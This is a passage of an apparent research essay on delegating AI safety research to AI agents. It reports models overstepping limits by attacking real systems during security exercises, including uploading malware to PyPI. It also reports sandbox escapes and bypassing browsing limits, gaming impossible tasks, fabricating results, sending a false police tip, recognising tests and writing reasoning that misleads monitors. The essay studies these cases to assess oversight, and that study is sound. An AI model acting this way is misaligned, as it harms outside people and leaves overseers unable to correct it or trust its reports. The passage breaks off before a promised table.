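Both figures depend on the conditions. When Opus 4.7 was instructed not to cheat, its cheating rate fell to 12.5 percent. The same instruction lowered the older Opus 4.6's rate only from 45 to 37.5 percent. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a single task in Apollo's tests, on which GPT-5.4 lied in 7 percent of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10 percent. Apollo found no deception by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour. Still, impossible tasks matter a great deal in research, where nobody knows in advance whether an idea can work.

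The rates are much lower in everyday work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would "strongly object to" in about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

Cheating also makes it harder to find out how capable a model is. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to The Decoder, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

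### Attacks on real systems

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

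Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight, so this wasn't scheming. But an agent that explains away inconvenient evidence is still a poor safety researcher.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour after deliberately giving models internet access and switching off some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 attempts by the models AISI tested to hack outsiders, including one to insert malicious code into an open-source project.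 AISI told The Record that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, but that it hadn't expected anything so severe or potentially deceptive.

OpenAI had a serious incident of its own that summer, an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. It responded with stricter isolation and monitoring, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack, using a task that no model could complete honestly. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38 percent of runs. Reward hacking can apparently lead to much worse behavior, which is a reason not to dismiss it as harmless.

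Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from tests and everyday use, some on US government websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

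Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The workarounds may matter more for safety research than the false tip, because experiments with AI researchers rely on similar restrictions to keep the answers hidden.

### Whether newer models behave better

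Anthropic also tested eight models in two kinds of simulation. One resembled the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked PyPI. The other gave models coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
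| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates of harmful action are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI was trying to provoke the misbehaviour. Even so, the table suggests that a weaker AI won't necessarily misbehave less often, although it can do less damage. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than the much more capable Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

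Whether the first AI can be trusted seems to depend more on its training than on its ability. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. It released the other version, which staff found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The tests Anthropic relied on did not show how much the choice mattered, and it now thinks leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake.

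OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, behaves much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But according to Forkast, AISI reported that Astra used malicious code and fake identities to carry out attacks in simulated environments, so the 0 percent result may not hold outside OpenAI's test.

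### Models that recognise tests

A good test result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 22.1 percent of samples, compared with 17.3 percent for an early version of GPT-5.4. Forkast reports that Apollo's figure for Astra at high reasoning effort was 41.1 percent. But it also reports 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, so the trend isn't smooth, and the figure seems to depend a lot on the version and the tests.

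If a model recognised 41 percent of tests and behaved perfectly in those but normally in the rest, the tests would miss 41 percent of its misbehaviour. A measured misbehaviour rate of 1 percent would then mean a true rate of about 1.7 percent, and developers could allow for the difference. But Apollo can count only the cases in which a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. If the model silently recognised 99 percent of the tests, the same measured rate would mean that it misbehaved every time it thought the situation was real.

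The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can also mistake a real situation for a fake one. Mythos 5 had written that at least part of its situation was fake while it was attacking real systems. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, models did severe harm only after writing the same thing, and they were right. Given Mythos 5's mistake, the exercise doesn't show that models would never do such harm for real. Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. AISI was also unsure how far the agent in its tests believed the scenario was fictional.

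A model that recognizes it is being tested can look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so developers can't simply correct their results for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

### Written reasoning that hides the problem

Most leading models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Developers have caught a lot of cheating by having another AI read it. But the reasoning isn't a complete record of how the model reached its decision, and it can be misleading.

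In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The model had repeatedly written that they were. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. It also ran one of its monitors on the incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at risk, so the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, compared with about 50 percent when it couldn't.

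OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it asked Astra to hide, and that it found no secret messages in ordinary-looking text.

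This makes Astra's better behaviour harder to interpret. A model will set off fewer alarms if it misbehaves less or if it reveals less, and both could be true of Astra. Forkast reports that two OpenAI researchers have publicly expressed concern about the decline. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has warned that this kind of monitoring could stop working if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

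Developers can monitor what a model does instead. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team discovered the July attacks after noticing unusual data transfers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Such monitoring should work well against break-ins, but a falsified research result doesn't set off a network alarm, so someone has to check the research itself.

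### Supervised and unsupervised research

The evidence supports using current models for research that people closely supervise. The models' known faults look much more like reward hacking and recklessness than scheming, and supervisors can limit the damage from the first two by cutting off the agent's internet access, keeping the answers on a separate machine, comparing the agent's claims with the logs and rerunning its best experiments. Telling the agent not to cheat also helps, at least with Opus 4.7. Supervisors could occasionally include an impossible task to see whether the agent admits that it failed.

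Unsupervised research is harder to trust. Clymer's imaginary researcher, whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, would face about 25 serious violations a day at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1 in 400, or about 12 at half that rate. Some might be made-up results, and other agents could build on them before anyone noticed. The developer would also have to be confident that no agent was scheming, even though models recognise many of its tests and their written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

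Current models seem reassuring largely because their misbehaviour is clumsy. Bowkis and colleagues note that it is often easy to catch because models write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. A competent schemer would be very unlikely to send the police a false tip about a homicide. This reassurance will fade as models become more careful, whether or not they become more honest.

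## Circular trust and shared errors

A developer that uses AI for safety research will also use AI to check that research, because there will be more of it than people can read. The developer's trust can then become circular. It trusts Agent N+1 because Agent N approved it, and it trusts Agent N's approval because Agent N did well on tests. But an AI helped design those tests, perhaps Agent N itself or a closely related model. If that AI had a blind spot, the tests and Agent N's review could both miss the same problems.

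Chen and colleagues' repair experiment was a small example, since Claude models both made the repairs and judged them.

Much of this checking is harmless. Two accountants can usefully check each other's books, because either could find a mistake and both can compare the books with the bank's records. A programmer can let an AI write a test for AI-written code, as long as the test fails when the code is wrong. Circularity does harm when the fault a check is meant to find would also produce a passing result. The value of a check depends on how likely a model with the fault would be to pass it. If a faulty model would pass as often as a sound one, passing is no evidence that a model is sound, however many times it happens.

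### A gauge that certifies itself

Philosophers use "bootstrapping" for a suspicious way of establishing that a source of information is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows but has never checked whether it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After a few weeks she has a long list of successes and no failures, so she decides that the gauge is reliable.

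This is a bad way to check a gauge, even an accurate one. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her reasoning from past cases are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that she has learned that the gauge works. Stewart Cohen argued more broadly that any theory makes this kind of self-certification too easy if it lets people learn things from a source before they know the source is reliable.

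Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She knows in advance that its result can't count against the gauge, and an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it. If she checked the gauge with a dipstick, the two readings could differ, so a match would be evidence that the gauge is accurate.

Titelbaum also imagines a king who has heard that a jester is a great seducer and orders him to describe his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it isn't. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so he learns nothing about whether the rumour is true. Training a model against an honesty test until it passes has a similar problem, because a dishonest model could also learn to pass.

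Some self-tests provide a little evidence. Cohen discusses people who test their own colour vision by looking at things. If colours seemed to change from one moment to the next, they would have reason to doubt their eyes. But if red things always looked green to them, the test would reveal no problem. Similarly, asking a model the same question twenty times can expose random errors but not a consistent one.

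### Rebuilding the boat at sea

A developer couldn't use AI or human researchers to test anything if, for safety, it refused to trust any source until another source had shown that it was reliable. The second source would need the same check, and so would the next, until the developer came back to a source it had already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the criterion, an ancient puzzle that might show that nobody knows anything.

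Coherentists reply that beliefs don't need a foundation because they can support each other. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without a dry dock. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, and in time they might replace them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he held that scientists may sometimes drop even a report of an observation when it conflicts with a theory.

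Alignment researchers are in much the same position as the sailors. They can have a model look for flaws in a test, run the improved test on the model, and then compare both with the results of an experiment. Scientists have always used this kind of mutual checking.

But beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. James Van Cleve objected that coherentism doesn't solve the problem with Roxanne, because she could go through the same steps and the only difference would be that all her beliefs became knowledge together at the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a related worry, the isolation objection. A set of beliefs can fit together without any connection to the world, and someone could invent a contradictory set that fits together equally well. Most leading coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs that are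 close to experience. On a common version of this view, coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility but can't create it from nothing.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses in court. If several witnesses agree, a jury may convict even if no single witness would be enough. But each witness must have some credibility, and they must not have copied the story from each other. Neurath's sailors also get information from outside the ship, because a bad plank lets in water.

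### A back door that the source code doesn't show

Programmers face a practical version of this problem. A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and programmers often use the old version of a compiler to compile the new one. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how someone could exploit this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

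1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the new compiler.
3. Compile this source code and install the result.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone can now read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler will put the back door into the next compiler, which will put it into the one after that. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

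The bootstrapping plan could go wrong in the same way. Agent N helps train and test Agent N+1, so it could pass on a hidden fault that doesn't appear in anything people read.

David A. Wheeler developed a remedy called diverse double-compiling, which he described in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose that a programmer suspects compiler A, which originally compiled itself. The programmer has A's source code and an unrelated compiler, T:

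1. Compile A's source code with T. The resulting compiler should behave as A's source code describes, although its machine code will differ from A's because T produced it.
2. Use this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with the original A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, the two should be identical, because two compilers that behave the same way have compiled the same source code. If A contains Thompson's trick, they will differ, because the trick isn't in the source code and T didn't add it. T can have other faults as long as it lacks that particular trick. To avoid detection, an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in compatible ways.

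This method shows that a compiler matches its source code, but someone still has to read the source code. A neural network has nothing equivalent to read. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from them everything the network will do. A developer could repeat a training run to confirm that the numbers came from the stated data and code, but this would also reproduce any fault that the training causes. Comparing two different networks is less conclusive than comparing compilers, because two sound networks can disagree for harmless reasons. Wheeler's principle is still useful: a checker can be imperfect as long as it doesn't share the fault it is looking for.

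### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

In mathematical logic, the problem takes a stricter form. Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, the agent can't prove that the successor is safe, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does.

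Write □P for "T proves P". For any T that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem is

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

T can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then P". If T proved L, it would also prove that it proves L, and from these two facts it would prove P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □L → □P. If T also proves □P → P, then it proves □L → P, which is L. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and from L and □L it proves P.

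To approve its successor, the agent has to prove that anything the successor does will be safe. The successor will act whenever T proves an action safe, so for every possible action the agent must prove

□(the action is safe) → the action is safe

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including driving off a cliff, so its safety proofs would be useless. The agent could instead prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe, but then it wouldn't need a successor.

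Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent is one that can approve a similar successor, which can approve another, like tiles that continue a pattern across a floor. An agent can avoid the obstacle if its proof system is stronger than its successor's. If it has an extra axiom stating that T is sound, it can approve a successor that uses T. But each generation must then be weaker than the last. An agent with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, can start a chain of ten successors, but the last will have no extra axioms and so can't approve another successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to let the chain continue indefinitely, but thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzles.

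Another partial answer replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues (2016), describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that works this way comes to trust its own future judgement. Roughly, if it learned only that it would later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it would now give the statement a probability of about 90 percent or more. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the reasoner needs only a high probability, not a proof.

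However, the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the method needs far too much computing power to be practical. The guarantee also concerns whether the reasoner's own later beliefs will be accurate, whereas a developer needs to know whether a different system will have good goals.

None of this applies directly to neural networks. They act without first needing a proof, and nobody knows how to express "this network is not scheming" as a mathematical statement about its weights. Developers approve models on statistical evidence, and Löb's theorem doesn't limit how strong that evidence can be. So the theorem doesn't show that the bootstrapping plan must fail, though it does show that even a perfectly reliable reasoner may be unable to certify a copy of itself using its own proof system.

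### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, and that the developer has to combine them into an overall safety assessment. Invented numbers can illustrate how much that assessment depends on whether the papers share an assumption.

Suppose that before reading the ten studies, the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each study would report "safe" with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming. All ten report "safe".

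If the studies are independent, each result doubles the odds that the model is safe, so ten results multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds start at 4 to 1 and end at 4,096 to 1, which leaves about a 0.02 percent chance of scheming.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that a schemer's hidden goal would show up in a certain kind of activity inside the model. There is a 20 percent chance that this is false, in which case the studies report "safe" with probability 0.8 whether the model is scheming or not. The probability of ten "safe" results from a schemer, divided by the probability of ten from a safe model, is

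0.8 × (0.4/0.8)¹⁰ + 0.2 × (0.8/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2008

The ten results now multiply the odds of safety by only about 5, from 4:1 to about 20:1. The chance of scheming is about 4.8 percent, nearly 200 times as high as before, even though the results are the same.

| "Safe" results | Chance of scheming, independent studies | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 7.0% |
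| 5 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 4.8% |

After the first few studies, more studies of the same kind hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false. A single "safe" result from an equally good study that didn't need the assumption would halve the chance of scheming to about 2.4 percent. Research on the assumption itself could help even more. If it reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20 to 2 percent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.5 percent.

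This developer at least knows what the assumption is. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about connections nobody has noticed. Agents may share training data or learn the same bias from the same reward model, human reviewers may share a prejudice, and a whole field may rely on one theory of how models behave. Any two papers may look unrelated even though a larger group is connected. The connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would simultaneously become unreliable.

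An agent could select a few key papers to leave people fewer connections to consider, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bayesian belief networks, which map how the probability of one claim depends on others, could help with the connections people know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a body of research into a few new studies, then checking whether a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to review, but if both agents accepted the same false assumption, the condensed studies would probably contain it too, and the check would still succeed.

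### How often different models make the same mistake

Copies of one model will share many errors. Several studies have found that models from different companies also share many errors, so using a mix of them is less of a remedy than it might seem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, versus 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and size.

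In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. This is a problem for bootstrapping, because shared errors may be most common among the models developers most want to use as checkers.

AI judges also favour models that resemble them. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model got 51 percent. Agent N might likewise overrate Agent N+1 if the developer built them in similar ways.

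Researchers can express shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first. In the main test of 1,000 pairs, the correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

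All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would probably not have happened even once. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, about as often as the best single judge. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

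People also disagree about many of the pairs, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable. But on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 independent ones.

Newer models don't seem to be any more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot replies. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In a separate test with ten judges based on smaller models, treating every vote as independent showed a significant difference between two sets of replies in up to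 28 percent of comparisons where a sounder test found none.

Using a different kind of AI as a check may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of judge, called a decision model. Some of these errors may come from unwritten conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data can't separate these causes from shared training.

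Some of these errors may come from unwritten conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data can't separate these causes from shared training.

### Unlike models, people and physical tests

Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent judges, but independence helps little without accuracy. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66 percent of the time, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set of questions, the mixed group did better, with 71.3 percent against 68 percent.

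A majority vote can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the correct answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. It would be better to investigate disagreements than to let the majority settle them.

Checking one model with a different one probably helps more against sabotage than against honest mistakes. These studies measured errors on ordinary questions, and two models that misread the same sentence don't necessarily share a hidden goal. Like Wheeler's second compiler, a rival company's model could be mediocre and still catch a scheming model, provided that it isn't part of the same scheme. But developers need to know where the second model came from. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company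 Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

People can also check AI systems, but it is hard to say how independent their checks are. Kohli estimated that panels of people contain about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel. However, the estimate treated the answer most people gave as correct, so it couldn't detect mistakes that most people shared. Models can also pick up human mistakes from the human writing and approval they learn from. A human check is most independent when the person looks at the raw results and reaches a verdict before seeing the AI's. Someone who reads only Agent N's summary of its tests on Agent N+1 is in much the same position as Roxanne with her gauge.

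Physical tests come closest to an independent check. Researchers could run the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers the key, and a network log can show whether a model sent data to an outside server. It doesn't matter much whether an AI proposed such a test, because the result doesn't depend on the AI's opinion. But no safe test of this kind can show whether a model would turn against people once it had the power to succeed.

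Researchers can partly avoid this circularity by planting faults. They can train some models to pursue a hidden goal, mix them with ordinary models, and measure how often their checks tell the two apart. Because they planted the faults, they know the right answers without asking an AI. A developer could use such experiments to estimate figures like the 0.8 and 0.4 in the example of the ten studies. The developer would still have to assume that a model trained to scheme resembles one that becomes a schemer by accident, and every study that used those figures would share that assumption.

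## Safety research that nobody can verify

Even if Agent N has no hidden goals and tries to do good research, its safety papers could be wrong and human reviewers could still find them convincing. How likely this is depends largely on whether checking research is much easier than doing it, which alignment researchers have argued about for years.

### Is checking easier than doing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a December 2022 post, Leike argues that people generally find it easier to evaluate work than to produce it. Football fans can tell who is winning even if they can't play. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. Employers judge their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working, and if they couldn't, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random.

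Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. For papers rated highly enough for a talk, they agreed on acceptance 94 percent of the time.

NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree about 63 percent of the time (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625), which makes the 77 percent agreement less impressive. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike limits his claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and says the evidence only suggests that the same is true of alignment research.

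Paul Christiano is more confident. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of practical research and development. But he adds that his main hopes for alignment don't depend on this.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is completely wrong about this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that anyone who researched in depth a keyboard, refrigerator, carpet or other household object made by someone else would usually find it worse than it should be, in ways that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't fully understand what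 they want or know what to look for.

One commenter replied that buyers have limited time and that popular products mostly turn out to contain clever ideas the buyer would never have thought of. This is a good reply for household goods, since a mediocre refrigerator still keeps food cold. It is less reassuring for safety research, where an unnoticed fault could be dangerous rather than merely inconvenient. Leike also gives an example that supports Wentworth. Food supplements often don't contain what the label promises, and manufacturers get away with it because customers would need a laboratory to find out.

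Yudkowsky objects that developers can train an AI to solve problems whose solutions they can verify, but if their judgement is flawed, the AI will learn to exploit the flaws. He imagines that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work, wants an AI that would tell it if its forecasts were groundless. The foundation holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong, but its judges always give the prize to someone reassuring. An AI that learns from those judges will learn to reassure them.

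### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

Both sides can be right about the same piece of work. It was very hard to check that the HAWK signature scheme had no flaws, and experts who reviewed it for two years missed a serious weakness. Once Claude had found an attack, researchers could easily confirm the weakness by running the attack.

Leike and Christiano are therefore right about research that produces something people can test, such as an attack, a bug or a training method meant to raise a score. They are also right about many criticisms of other research, because readers can often confirm a mistake once someone points it out. Wentworth and Yudkowsky are right about research that concludes that nothing important is missing, at least when nobody has a complete list of what to look for. An overall safety assessment has to reach this kind of conclusion.

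AIs that critique or debate research help by pointing out flaws for people to confirm. But when they find no flaws, people still have to decide whether the work is sound or the AIs missed something.

Leike accepts that some work is hard to check, especially if its author is hiding something. For example, someone can plant a back door in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know the trick would read the training code and see nothing wrong. If the code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could even be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

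Commenters on Leike's 2022 proposal, *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, use cryptography to explore how people learn to check things. One says it is obviously easier to recognise a good encryption system than to invent one. Another replies that cryptographers first had to discover the attacks that a good system must resist. Designing the AES standard may have taken only about a tenth as much effort as discovering those attacks, and there is still no proof that it is secure.

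Alignment researchers have done much less of this groundwork. One commenter places alignment between mathematics, where checking is far easier than discovering, and fields that depend on complicated judgements. Another argues that mathematics and physics are easy to check because they have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment still lacks. That seems right, and it suggests that better definitions could make some alignment research easier to check.

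An argument in the same discussion uses invented numbers to show how bad the problem could be. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible alignment proposals would convince a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. If an AI picked a convincing proposal at random, the proposal would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, which is practically zero. More careful reviewing would reduce the number of convincing failures. One guess in the discussion is that 2³⁰⁰ proposals would pass a quick check during training, while only 2¹⁵⁰ would still convince Christiano after five years of thought. Even then, nearly all of the convincing proposals would be wrong.

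This argument proves too much, because it applies equally to proposals by people, who sometimes get things right. Nobody picks proposals at random. How likely a proposal is to be right depends on how its author arrived at it, and people often know something about that when the author is human.

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A student can reasonably trust a physics textbook without checking every equation because they know something about the professors who wrote it. Researchers also often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so people need to check its research more thoroughly than a colleague's.

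### How an honest agent can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in AI-written alignment research will be harder to find than mistakes in human research, even if no agent is scheming. One reason is that developers train agents to win human approval. An agent loses reward for a mistake that reviewers notice but not for one they miss, so the mistakes that survive training will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching.

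Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, so a reviewer might not think to check for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the tested model could read the name and realise it was being tested. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from small clues in the style, so they might recognise a test from wording that looks ordinary to a person.

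Agents may also produce more research than people can carefully review. At Leike's figure of 12 hours per paper, reviewing 1,000 papers would take 12,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. If agents can write that many papers in a week, reviewers will be under pressure to skim them. Some arguments may be impossible for anyone to follow, even with more time, because they use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns that an agent learned from more data than a person could read.

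Mistakes can spread further once agents choose how to measure progress. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents tried to raise a measure that people had invented, called "performance gap recovered". If an agent invents the next measure and nobody notices a flaw in it, every later study that uses it will have the same flaw. Because the agents share weights and training data, their errors will often be related.

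Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how large any of these effects are. People can still easily catch many of current models' mistakes, but the argument about approval is especially worrying because it gives a reason to expect mistakes to get harder to find as training continues.

### What training can do to a thousand papers

Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, and 300 of them have a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the flawed papers and never reject a sound one. They accept 730 papers, of which 30, or about 4 percent, are flawed.

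The developer then trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts. Of the next 1,000 papers the agents write, 300 are still flawed, but the agents have learned to avoid the flaws that reviewers notice, so the reviewers now catch only 40 percent of the flawed papers. They accept 880 papers, and 180 of these, or about 20 percent, are flawed.

Training could also have worked as the developer hoped. It might have taught the agents to write sound papers in place of 150 of the flawed ones that reviewers used to catch. The table compares the two outcomes:

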